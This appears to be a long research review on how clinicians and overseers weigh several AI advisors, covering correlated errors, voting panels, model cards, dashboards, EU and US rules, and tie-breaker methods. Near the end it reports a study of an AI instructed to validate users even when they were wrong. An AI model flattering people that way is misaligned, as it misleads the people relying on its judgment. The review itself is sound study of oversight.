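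Small groups produce false patterns. Suppose B is equally good on every kind of scan, with an accuracy of 80%, and a hospital divides a log of 1,000 scans into 20 groups of 50. There is a 71% chance that B will be right on 70% or fewer of the scans in at least one group. A hospital searching the log for weaknesses could easily report this chance result as a behavior description. Before telling clinicians about a weakness, it should check whether the weakness also appears in later scans.

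Small groups can also hide real differences between advisors. A log of 100 scans would include only about 20 of children. If A is right on 60% of such scans and B on 80%, with independent errors, B would still tie with A or score lower about one time in nine. Detecting a gap smaller than these 20 points can require hundreds of shared scans in each group, just as it can for the whole log.

The hospital can reduce these errors with shrinkage, which pulls each group's figure toward the advisor's overall accuracy. If A is right on 6 of 10 children's scans and B on 8 of 10, adding 20 imaginary cases to each record at that advisor's overall accuracy gives 79% for A and 80% for B, so the clinician has little reason to switch. If the raw percentages are the same after 100 children's scans, the adjusted figures are 65% and 80%, and she should clearly prefer B.

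Groups can also overlap. A child's scan from an older machine belongs to two groups, and B might be strong on one and weak on the other. A decision tree avoids this by putting every case in one group, but each extra question leaves fewer cases in each final group. Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 method allowed regions to overlap and took a majority vote among the rules that applied.

With three advisors and ten groups, the clinician would have 30 accuracy figures to remember, plus the errors that advisors share within each group. A computer could spare her from memorizing these by showing only the three accuracy figures that apply to the current scan. But people do not always use such information well, as the case-by-case recommendations on traffic lights and exam questions showed. More detail also does not guarantee a better choice between advisors. The AI router that was given descriptions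 of every model's strengths still chose the best overall model each time.

All of these experiments used a single AI, and participants chose between its answer and their own. The results therefore do not show how well people can compare several advisors' records on the same kind of case. That comparison may be easier in one respect, because the clinician would have measured figures for every option instead of guessing her own accuracy. But she would have to resist following A out of habit on the few children's scans where B is the better choice.

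## How people read agreement and disagreement among advisors

The clinician can see whether A, B and C agree on each scan, but usually not how often they have been right when they agreed, so she has to judge for herself how much weight to give their agreement. People tend to respond to how closely advisors agree and pay too little attention to whether the advisors reached their answers separately.

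### Neglect of dependence

Advisors are dependent if they rely on the same evidence or tend to make the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Most research on how people handle dependence among advisors concerns advice in general, not AI. Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, report three experiments in which people combined several advisors' estimates of an event's probability. The experiments varied how well the advisors' cues predicted the event and how strongly those cues correlated with one another. When the cues are highly correlated, a second advisor adds little information, so people should be less sure of the combined estimate. But their confidence depended mainly on how predictable the event seemed, how far the advisors agreed and how confident the advisors said they were, and it did not respond to the correlation.

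Budescu and Yu's explanation is system neglect, which Strueder and Windschitl describe as focusing on the signals a system produces and overlooking the properties of the system itself. The clinician can see B's and C's answers on her screen, but she would have to infer how much their errors overlap.

Showing people that advisors' answers are dependent may not be enough, however. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), people estimated the calories in various foods, then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a blog post that quotes the paper, describes the procedure. Participants saw three estimates on each trial, with a notice explaining where they came from. On half of the trials, the three were a random draw from 100 earlier estimates. On the other half, they came from the estimates closest to the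 participant's own first answer.

Estimates chosen for their similarity to a person's own can do little to correct that person's errors. Yet they raised participants' confidence, while randomly chosen estimates did not. Participants bet on the accuracy of their final answers 58% of the time after seeing similar estimates and 42% after random ones. An earlier conference summary by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) reports that participants' answers were more accurate with independent opinions, and that participants knew on each trial how the opinions had been sampled.

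People can endorse the right principle and still fail to apply it. In four other experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the supporting reports came from one primary source as when they came from independent sources. This happened even right after participants had said that a consensus of independent sources was more believable. If a hospital tells the clinician that B and C run on the same underlying model, she may understand the warning and still feel reassured by their two "no" answers.

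*Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* (Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) reports six experiments. People who could choose their advisors preferred those with dependent errors only when this did not reduce accuracy. But when people received both kinds of advice in turn, they generally gave more weight to the dependent kind, even when it was less accurate.

People moved less toward independent advisors mainly because of where their own estimates fell relative to the advice. Suppose a clinician measures a lesion at 14 millimetres. If three dependent advisors say 17, 18 and 19, her figure lies outside their range, and she will probably move toward them. If three independent advisors say 12, 19 and 23, her figure lies within their range and looks acceptable. Both sets average 18, and the second average is likely to be more accurate, but she moves toward it less.

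### When people do account for dependence

Strueder and Windschitl turned their example of the two tennis scouts into an experiment that made dependence much easier to notice. In two versions with about 240 people each, participants estimated the doubles team's chances after one scout's forecast and again after the second's. Either both scouts had watched the whole team, or each had watched a different player. Participants knew that the players had been paired at random.

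A second forecast predicting the same outcome moved people further toward certainty when the scouts had separate evidence than when they shared it. In the first experiment, the average shift on a nine-point scale was 0.38 points with separate evidence and 0.22 with shared evidence. The second experiment, in which the two forecasts differed slightly, produced similar figures. The effect was less consistent when both scouts thought the team would probably lose.

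The wording of the forecasts also mattered. In the first experiment, people shifted by 0.45 points on average when both scouts used phrases such as "rather likely", but by only 0.15 when both gave percentages. Wording had a larger effect than independence, although it did not change how sensitive people were to independence. A workspace that translates A's and B's probabilities into words could make their agreement more persuasive without adding any evidence.

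People did even better in a visual task. One hundred participants watched pairs of stars appear along a horizontal line, with a new pair every fifth of a second, and decided whether a source on the left or the right was producing them. The positions of the two stars were positively correlated in some trials, which made the second star partly redundant, and negatively correlated in others, which made each pair more informative. Participants were not warned when the correlation changed between trials. They underestimated it slightly but otherwise adjusted the weight of the evidence almost as well as an ideal observer.

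These participants saw the correlation directly, whereas people in the advice experiments had to work out its consequences from a description. Each trial could also show many pairs from the same source, so participants could see how the two stars moved together without knowing the correct answer. The clinician sees only one set of answers per scan, and she can learn how often B and C are wrong together only from a log with known outcomes.

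The tennis experiments fall between these extremes. Participants read about the dependence, but the setting was simple and had only two advisors. Strueder and Windschitl suspect that people would pay less attention to independence if there were more advisors, because the level of agreement would be more prominent.

Experience may help people who neglect correlation. In one investment task, people who watched samples of returns from two correlated assets neglected the correlation less in later decisions. A hospital could have clinicians practice on logged scans, including cases where B and C were wrong together, though this might not work as well with advisors as it did with assets.

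### Panels of three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba provide the most direct evidence on how people respond to agreement among several AIs. Their AIs were decision trees, each 70% accurate. Participants made their own prediction first and then read each AI's answer in turn, with a short explanation written by a language model.

The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it. The second column gives the chance that the majority would be right if the AIs erred independently.

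| How the AIs voted | Majority right, if independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People sensibly followed larger majorities more often. But when advisors are equally accurate and independent, only the margin matters. A vote of 4 to 1 is worth as much as 3 to 0, and 3 to 2 as much as 2 to 1, because opposing votes cancel out. In all three tasks, people switched less often in the larger panel at the same margin. Different people saw the two panel sizes, and the study did not test these comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, people respond to the proportion of advisors who agree and give too little weight to a majority in a larger panel.

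Five AIs gave no reliable improvement over one, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to the confusion that near-even splits cause. Advice improved people's accuracy in all three tasks when the vote was 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, but in none when it was 3 to 2.

Tsuchiya and Baba also conclude that one dissenting AI reduces the pressure to conform, and they recommend showing minority views. A single dissenter among five made people switch less often on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not reliably on income. Switching less helps only if the majority people resist is wrong. On reoffending, people who had first disagreed with the majority took its correct advice 68% of the time when it was unanimous and 35% of the time when one AI dissented. They were no better at keeping their own correct answers, and their final accuracy in these cases fell from 67% to 37%. On income, final accuracy in such cases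 rose from 56% to 75%, but that change could be due to chance.

The income results also show that unanimous advice can mislead, and that it was least reliable when it contradicted the participant's first answer and so could change their mind. When three AIs unanimously contradicted that answer, participants switched 84% of the time and were right in the end 57% of the time. Since participants kept their own answer in only 16% of these cases, the AIs must have been right in between 41% and 73% of them. If the AIs' errors had been independent, they would have been right in about 88%, even after allowing for the participant's contrary judgment. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

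Some participants described feeling pressure to go along with the majority, while others treated the advice as a vote count. Tsuchiya and Baba think both played a part. In a second study, 88 more people received advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These human features changed neither participants' accuracy nor how often they followed the majority.

### A second opinion on one AI

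Disagreement can make people doubt good advice as well as bad. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help, and some always saw a second opinion too. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from other people. These opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, especially when they often disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, though participants took longer and were more confident in their correct decisions. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from a person or another AI.

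Many of the disagreements occurred when the AI was right, which limited the benefit. The same would happen if the clinician relied on A and used B as a check. If both have their usual accuracies and their errors are independent, A is right in 57% of their disagreements. If B's disagreement makes her drop A's answer, she will be wrong more often than right in those cases.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one relied less on the AI's wrong answers than similar people who never saw a second opinion, and they didn't reject more of its right answers. This held only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The result is promising but less secure than the others, because people who requested second opinions may have differed from those who didn't in ways the comparison didn't account for.

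### Agreement within a single AI

One AI can also appear to offer several opinions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall recommendation, and half also saw its separate recommendations based on the photographs and the technical specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time, whether the two separate recommendations agreed or not. Participants weren't told that agreement was uninformative about whether the AI was right, and they received no feedback that would have let them learn this.

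| The two assessments | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more when they could see agreement among advisors, whether the AI was right or wrong, while seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Showing people this information therefore changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

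Accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points when people could see the agreement, because the AI was right three times out of four. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the display would have lowered their accuracy. A test that measures only accuracy could therefore make a display look helpful when it merely encourages people to follow a good AI.

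Both assessments came from the same model, so the comparison with several advisors is imperfect. But the clinician would face much the same situation if B and C ran on one underlying model and she did not know it. Explanations raised accuracy, but again did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, or stating what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. The first option would have prevented the extra over-reliance but also given up the 3.8-point gain. The second depends on whether conflict predicts errors, which a hospital can check in its log.

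### Reporting what each pattern of agreement is worth

The joint record described earlier contains the necessary figures. When A, B and C agree, the screen could read: "All three agreed on 580 past scans. They were right on 544 and wrong on 36." Each possible split among the three would have its own line.

With this format, the clinician would not have to judge the advisors' dependence herself, which people do badly. In the used-car experiment, it would have shown that the AI was right on 75% of listings both when its two assessments agreed and when they disagreed, so participants would have had no reason to find agreement reassuring.

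The record should also separate unanimous yeses from unanimous noes. Suppose all three advisors returned yes on 80 of the 580 scans, 69 of them correctly, and no on the other 500, 475 of them correctly. A unanimous no is then right 95% of the time. The remaining 5% of those scans were urgent, which is just above the 4.8% at which a review becomes worthwhile, given how harmful a miss is. The log is too short to settle such a close case, but it does show that unanimity is not enough to dismiss a scan. Three yes/no advisors can produce only eight patterns of answers, but five can produce 32, and many of those would have too few cases to be useful.

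Even these counts would leave out the clinician's own reading. If all three advisors contradict her, she needs to know how often they have been right when they all contradicted her or clinicians like her. Judging by the income task, that rate may be far below their usual accuracy when unanimous. To calculate it, the hospital would have to log each clinician's reading before she saw the advice.

The format still needs direct testing. People may ignore the counts, as they have ignored other information about dependence, or they may see "544 of 580" and stop looking at scans on which the advisors agree. An experiment could give some people these counts and others only each advisor's accuracy, using one panel whose agreement predicts correct answers and another whose agreement doesn't. If the counts work, people who see them should follow unanimous advice from the first panel more often than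 from the second, and make better decisions than a majority vote would.

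## Model cards and dashboards as carriers of the record

A hospital can count how often each pattern of agreement was right only if it keeps its own log. Before the hospital starts using an AI, most of what it knows about it comes from the developer, often in a model card. Once the AI is in use, the hospital can build a dashboard that summarizes recent recommendations and their outcomes. Model cards are easier to get, but only a dashboard can show how A, B and C did on the clinician's own scans.

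### What model cards report

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short summaries in a standard format. Each card describes the model, its intended use, its training and test data, performance measures, results for different groups, and any ethical concerns or caveats. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, point out that the format relies on developers to report accurately. Writing a card takes a lot of work, and developers often leave out details such as results by group.

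The large AI laboratories now publish longer documents, usually called system cards, with their new models. These describe the model and its safeguards and list benchmark scores, but much of their length covers tests for dangerous abilities and misbehavior. A hospital might use a system card when deciding whether to buy a product built on the model, but the clinician can't tell from a science exam score how often that product misses a bleed.

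### Checking a card against what weighting needs

US hospitals have had a more relevant kind of card. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic health record software has had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. The Nonalgorithmic blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

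Several of these lines could help the clinician. If B's intended patients are all adults, she has reason to discount B on children's scans. If B and C have the same developer or training data, she has reason to suspect shared errors, though models from different developers share many errors too. The line on validation could show whether the developer tested B at hospitals like hers.

Crisan and colleagues built a more ambitious, interactive card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The model's ordinary card gave only its accuracy. The interactive card also let readers see results for particular groups of sentences, define new groups, try out their own sentences and upload their own data. The table compares this card and the federal one with what an overseer needs to weight several advisors.

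| What weighting needs | Federal source attributes | Interactive card |
|---|---|---|
| Types of error | Performance figures, but not necessarily hit and false-alarm rates | Accuracy, precision and recall |
| Calibration | Only if the developer reports it | Not among the measures shown |
| Results by kind of case | Mainly demographic groups | Preset groups and any that the reader defines |
| Results on the overseer's own cases | Only if someone has tested the tool there | Yes, if the reader uploads labeled data |
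| Sample sizes | Only if the developer reports them | A warning when a group is small |
| Errors shared with other models | No | No |

Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of an AI's yes answers that are right, so it depends on how common urgent scans were in the test. Suppose a card lists a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%, from a test of 1,000 scans of which 100 were urgent. The AI flagged 80 of the urgent scans and 120 of the other 900, so its false-alarm rate was 13%. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, its precision would be 86% in a test where half the scans were urgent. The clinician can't compare two advisors' precision unless both cards also give the share of test scans that were urgent.

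### Why shared errors don't fit on one card

Crisan and colleagues deliberately left out comparisons between models because they saw a card's purpose as informing readers about a single model. A card about B alone therefore cannot show which errors B shares with C, however complete it is. Adding C's card would not help, because readers can't work out the overlap from separate accuracy figures.

Each developer could publish its model's answer to every case in a shared public test. Anyone could then compare B's and C's answers and count their joint errors, at least on that test. This is more practical than having developers test their models against others and publish the overlap, because there are too many combinations to cover. Fifty products form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 trios, and none of the published results would include the next product released.

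Data that pair two models' answers to the same question already exist for chatbots. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes votes from LMArena, a website where people see two models' answers to their question and choose the better one. In 2,143 comparisons on mathematics problems with a definite answer, both models were right 67% of the time and exactly one was right 23% of the time. Both were wrong in the remaining 10% or so, roughly twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. These figures are approximate because two AI models judged which answers were correct, but they could not have been calculated from the models' separate scores.

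### How dashboards go wrong

A dashboard can show joint errors if it draws on the joint record described earlier. For each scan, that record should also include each advisor's version, the clinician's final decision, and when and how someone established the correct answer. If some answers recorded as correct are wrong, the whole dashboard can be misleading.

Correct answers often arrive late, some later than others. Suppose 100 of last month's scans were urgent, and B flagged 75 of them. Doctors confirmed those 75 bleeds within a day, but they have found only 10 of the 25 that B missed so far. The dashboard would show 75 hits and 10 misses, a hit rate of 88% instead of 75%. The hospital could leave out scans less than three months old, but then it might take three months to notice that B had become worse.

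If a hospital learns the truth only about the scans it reviews further, it won't see the misses, which is why system Y looked better than X earlier despite doing more harm. The figures from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, have a similar gap. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. These figures reveal a serious problem, but they don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong.

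A hospital can fill this gap by checking a random sample of the scans on which nobody acted. Suppose the clinician sends 200 of 1,000 scans for review, and experts check 80 of the other 800 and find two urgent ones. Each checked scan represents ten, so the best estimate is 20 missed scans. With only two found, the true number could plausibly be from 2 to 70, so the hospital would need to keep sampling for some time.

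The AI's advice can also influence what the log counts as correct. Suppose the log uses the clinician's final reading as the truth, and she reads every scan correctly except that she adopts 40% of B's mistakes. B is right on 75% of scans, but the log also marks it as right on the 10% where she copied its mistake, so its recorded accuracy is 85%. A's recorded accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, because A was usually right on the scans where the clinician and B were both wrong. The dashboard now ranks B well ahead of A, although A is more accurate, and B's lead grows as she relies on it more.

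To avoid this, the hospital needs correct answers from later evidence, such as a follow-up scan, or from experts who haven't seen the advice. It should be especially wary of using approval ratings instead. Jung and colleagues found that when exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem on LMArena was right, voters preferred it only 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because of how the answers were explained.

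### When an update ends the record

Suppose the vendor replaces B with a new version. The old version was right on 750 of 1,000 scans, and the new one is right on 45 of its first 50. The hospital could ignore the update, start a new record, or discount the old record by counting it as a smaller number of scans.

| Treatment of the old record | Calculation | B's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the update | 795 of 1,050 | 75.7% |
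| Discount the old record to 50 scans | 82.5 of 100 | 82.5% |
| Restart | 45 of 50 | 90.0% |

If the hospital ignores the update, the new version's results will hardly affect the estimate for months. Restarting the record avoids this, but with only 50 scans the new version's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Discounting the old record is a form of shrinkage, with the old version's accuracy as the starting estimate. The right discount depends on how much B has changed. The hospital might count the old record as several hundred scans after a small correction, but as ten or none if the underlying model is new.

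Where possible, the best option is to run the new version on stored scans whose correct answers the hospital already knows. This can produce a long record in a day and allows a paired comparison of the two versions. If the new version corrects 40 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 scans and makes 20 new ones, B's accuracy has risen from 75% to 77%, and such an uneven split between corrections and new mistakes would be unlikely to arise by chance.

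Re-running the stored scans also updates the joint record. In the log described earlier, B and C were both wrong on 180 scans. Suppose C was also wrong on 10 of the 40 scans that B now gets right, and on 15 of the 20 that B now gets wrong. B and C would then both be wrong on 185 scans. If A's errors are still independent of theirs, the majority vote will be right on only about one more scan in 1,000, even though B's accuracy rose by two points. A clinician could not learn this from a card that reported only the new version's higher accuracy.

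Stored scans have limits too. If the vendor has received them, it may have used them to train the new version, which could then do better on them than on new scans, as Behzad and colleagues' income predictor did on people in its training data. Stored scans may also differ from those of today's patients. The hospital should therefore use the results as a strong starting estimate and update it with new scans.

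Vendors may also change a model without announcing it. A hospital could detect this by running the same 200 scans through each advisor every month and looking for changed answers. Some language models give different answers to the same input, so the hospital would first need to know how much their answers vary without an update.

### Do better formats improve decisions?

Most studies of cards and dashboards have asked whether people like and understand them. Far fewer have measured whether people then make better decisions.

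Crisan and colleagues interviewed 10 experts about early designs of an interactive model card, then had 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning try a working version. Eighteen of the analysts found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four said the text, visuals and options overloaded them with information. All the analysts saw the ordinary card first and received a demonstration of the interactive one, which may have made the interactive card seem clearer. The researchers did not test whether the interactive card helped analysts use the model's answers correctly.

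All ten experts interviewed doubted that non-experts would understand a model card or know how to act on it, which suggests why a good-looking card might not help. One expert thought the model did well on a group of sentences until they noticed how small the group was. A clinician in a hurry could easily miss the same detail, so the sample size belongs beside the percentage it supports.

Shorter documents also score well on usability. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), developers gave a short card an average usability score of 67 and a longer report 59, while compliance experts gave the card 69 and the report 58. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions, and the usability scores don't show which document led to better decisions.

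*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews with people about labels showing an AI model's accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness. Several participants understood the color coding only when they saw a second label, which suggests that showing A, B and C side by side could make their differences clearer. The interviews also suggest that people pay attention to whatever a label displays. If a hospital's dashboard gives B's response time as much space as its hit rate, the clinician may give speed more weight than it deserves.

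Jung and colleagues' leaderboard study comes closest to comparing several AIs by their records. The researchers analyzed votes from LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. The votes covered 53 models from April to July 2025, and about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. Rankings changed considerably between kinds of prompt. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

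The researchers built a screen on which users could choose the kinds of prompt that mattered to them, give some more weight than others, and see how the ranking changed. Ten practitioners each used it to choose one of ten models for a task such as tutoring or customer service. They used the record in sensible ways:

- One dismissed a model's 100% win rate in a mathematics category because it rested on few comparisons, and another added related categories to get a larger sample.
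- Two doubled the weight of categories that mattered most to them. Another mentally discounted a weakness in comparing decimals because students could probably handle that themselves.
- Several read example prompts to check that a category matched their needs or to see why a model had won.

This is encouraging, because people checked sample sizes and kinds of case without being required to. But they were experienced AI users in sessions of about 45 minutes, and the researchers didn't measure whether their choices were right, though one participant reported choosing with more confidence. Participants also chose a model once for a whole task, so the study doesn't show whether a clinician could use such a screen to settle a disagreement over one scan.

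Adjustable weights also let people get the ranking they already prefer. In the earlier example, where A was better on adults' scans and B on children's, anyone who favors B could rank it first by giving children's scans enough weight. Jung and colleagues warn that users' settings may reflect narrow aims or organizational biases. A hospital can limit this by setting the weights before anyone sees the ranking, based on its actual mix of patients and the harm of each error.

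Two experiments with a single AI looked at effects on people's behavior. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people used an AI that answered questions about images, and saw a score for the quality of its explanation. They responded to the number itself, and changing the score's name, for example to "AI confidence", made almost no difference to their accuracy or over-reliance. A clinician might likewise treat "86% precision" as "86% accuracy", so a dashboard should use the same measure for every advisor and avoid figures that are easily mistaken for other measures.

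The other experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), analyzed data from 2,610 people who talked with an AI instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One version of the label warned that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. A general warning is much less useful than a track record, but the result is a good reason not to judge a model card by people's opinions of the AI after reading it.

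The earlier experiments with behavior descriptions, lessons and group accuracy measured decisions directly and found modest, uneven gains. Text and graphs worked about equally well in the baseball experiments, so changing only the presentation may matter less than changing the information. No study in this group gave people a full card or dashboard for several AIs and measured how accurately they judged individual cases.

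### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest requirements, but they don't yet apply to the systems that matter most here. Article 13, as published in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, how it was measured, and known circumstances that may affect performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output.

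An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two new dates for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some in education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Scan-reading software is normally a medical device, so it would fall in the later group. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

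On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5. Under the rule, the US requirement to provide the 31 source attributes ends on December 28. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the requirements for developers to keep the attributes up to date and manage the tools' risks.

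According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy and monitor the tools. Both sides could be right, since a clinician with a patient waiting is unlikely to read 31 entries about each of three systems, but the people who design her dashboard need much of that information.

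Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts, request them again after every update, do their own monitoring of the tools, and record when staff overrule them. A hospital with several AI advisors should also ask for advance notice of updates and the right to run new versions on its stored scans.

Neither the source attributes nor Articles 13 and 14 require anyone to compare one system's errors with another's. Each developer only has to describe its own system, so the vendors of A, B and C could all comply without anyone discovering that B and C miss the same scans.

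## Overseers compared with fixed weighting rules

If the hospital has built its own joint record of how often each pattern of answers from A, B and C was right, it could show the clinician a summary and let her decide. It could instead program a fixed weighting rule, a formula that turns the three recommendations into a decision using weights from the record, with no human judgment on the individual scan. The formula always accounts for the errors B and C share, but it can't take into account facts outside its inputs, such as the patient's fall down the stairs that morning. If the hospital can use either, the summary is worth showing only if the clinician makes better decisions with it than the formula would.

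Researchers have not directly compared overseers of several AI advisors with fixed weighting rules. The closest evidence comes from experiments with one AI and from hurricane forecasting, where professionals have worked for years with many models and a public record of their errors.

### A second person as tie-breaker

The simplest alternative to advice-taking, the hybrid confirmation tree, needs no track record. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* compared this method with ordinary advice-taking, where one person decides after seeing the AI's recommendation. The comparison used 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets, each with a single AI, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest.

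The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. However, no pairs actually worked this way. The researchers calculated what each possible pair would have decided with the AI, using judgments that people had made alone on the same cases. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might judge it differently. The method also takes more work, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

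The person and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. The table shows what happened then.

| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Advice-taker ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advice-takers mostly kept their own answers. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI far more often. This agreement gained about 8 points when the AI was right and lost about 4 when it was wrong.

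Always following the AI would have done as well on average as the tie-breakers did. In every 100 cases, it would have settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. By the rounded figures in the table, tie-breakers also settled about 21 correctly, and advice-takers between 17 and 18. The tie-breaker method therefore beats the AI alone only on some tasks, mainly those where people are about as accurate as the AI or better.

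### When taking advice works better

*Beyond AI advice* explains these results with signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory turns *g* and *b*, the shares of good and bad advice that a person accepts after disagreeing with the AI, into two numbers:

*d*′ = *z*(*g*) − *z*(*b*) and *c* = −[*z*(*g*) + *z*(*b*)] / 2.

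The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, *d*′, is zero if the person accepts good and bad advice equally often. The response bias, *c*, is positive if the person tends to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

The average rates in the table give a *d*′ of about 0.43 for advice-takers and 0.48 for tie-breakers, so the two groups were almost equally poor at telling when the AI was right. They differed mainly in *c*, which was 0.63 for advice-takers and −0.31 for tie-breakers. Averages over ten datasets can obscure differences between the datasets, but these suggest that the tie-breaker method did better mostly because it gave the AI more influence.

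If all errors are independent, *p* is each person's accuracy and *q* the AI's, the tie-breaker method is right with probability

*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*.

A tie-breaker is therefore equivalent to an advice-taker who accepts good advice with probability *p* and bad advice with probability 1 − *p*. The next table compares tie-breaking with other ways of settling disagreements, again with people right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%.

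| Who settles disagreements | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-taker with the average rates from the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Second person | 70% | 30% | 82.6% |
| Advice-taker with good discrimination | 80% | 20% | 86.4% |

An advice-taker who accepts 20% of the bad advice needs to accept at least 64% of the good advice to match the second person. A track record could help only if it makes the advice-taker better at telling good advice from bad or corrects a bias toward rejecting good advice.

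Taking advice is also more accurate than the tie-breaker method when the AI is much more accurate than people and they follow its advice freely. In the dataset on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. With those accuracies, the formula predicts that the tie-breaker method would be right 69% of the time, because the tie-breaker is little better than a coin flip. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given 87%.

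The researchers also tested 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The tie-breaker method was clearly better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three, all of which used the hotel reviews. Including these conditions, the model predicted the better method in 37 of 41 comparisons.

The tie-breaker's ability also matters. People did better with a tie-breaker of average or high ability than with AI advice, but slightly worse with one of low ability. A hospital could ask a junior clinician to read every scan and a senior one to settle disagreements with the AI. Nobody has tested this with three AI systems, which would also require the hospital to define a single AI answer, perhaps by majority vote or a weighted formula.

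### Radiologists and AI predictions

Medical professionals can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than most of them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The pooled judgment of five specialists served as the correct answer. In the paper's latest version (November 2025), the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their average performance.

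The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists were unsure and hurt when the radiologists were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit, because moving part of the way toward better information still helps on average, but treating overlapping evidence as independent can make a judgment worse.

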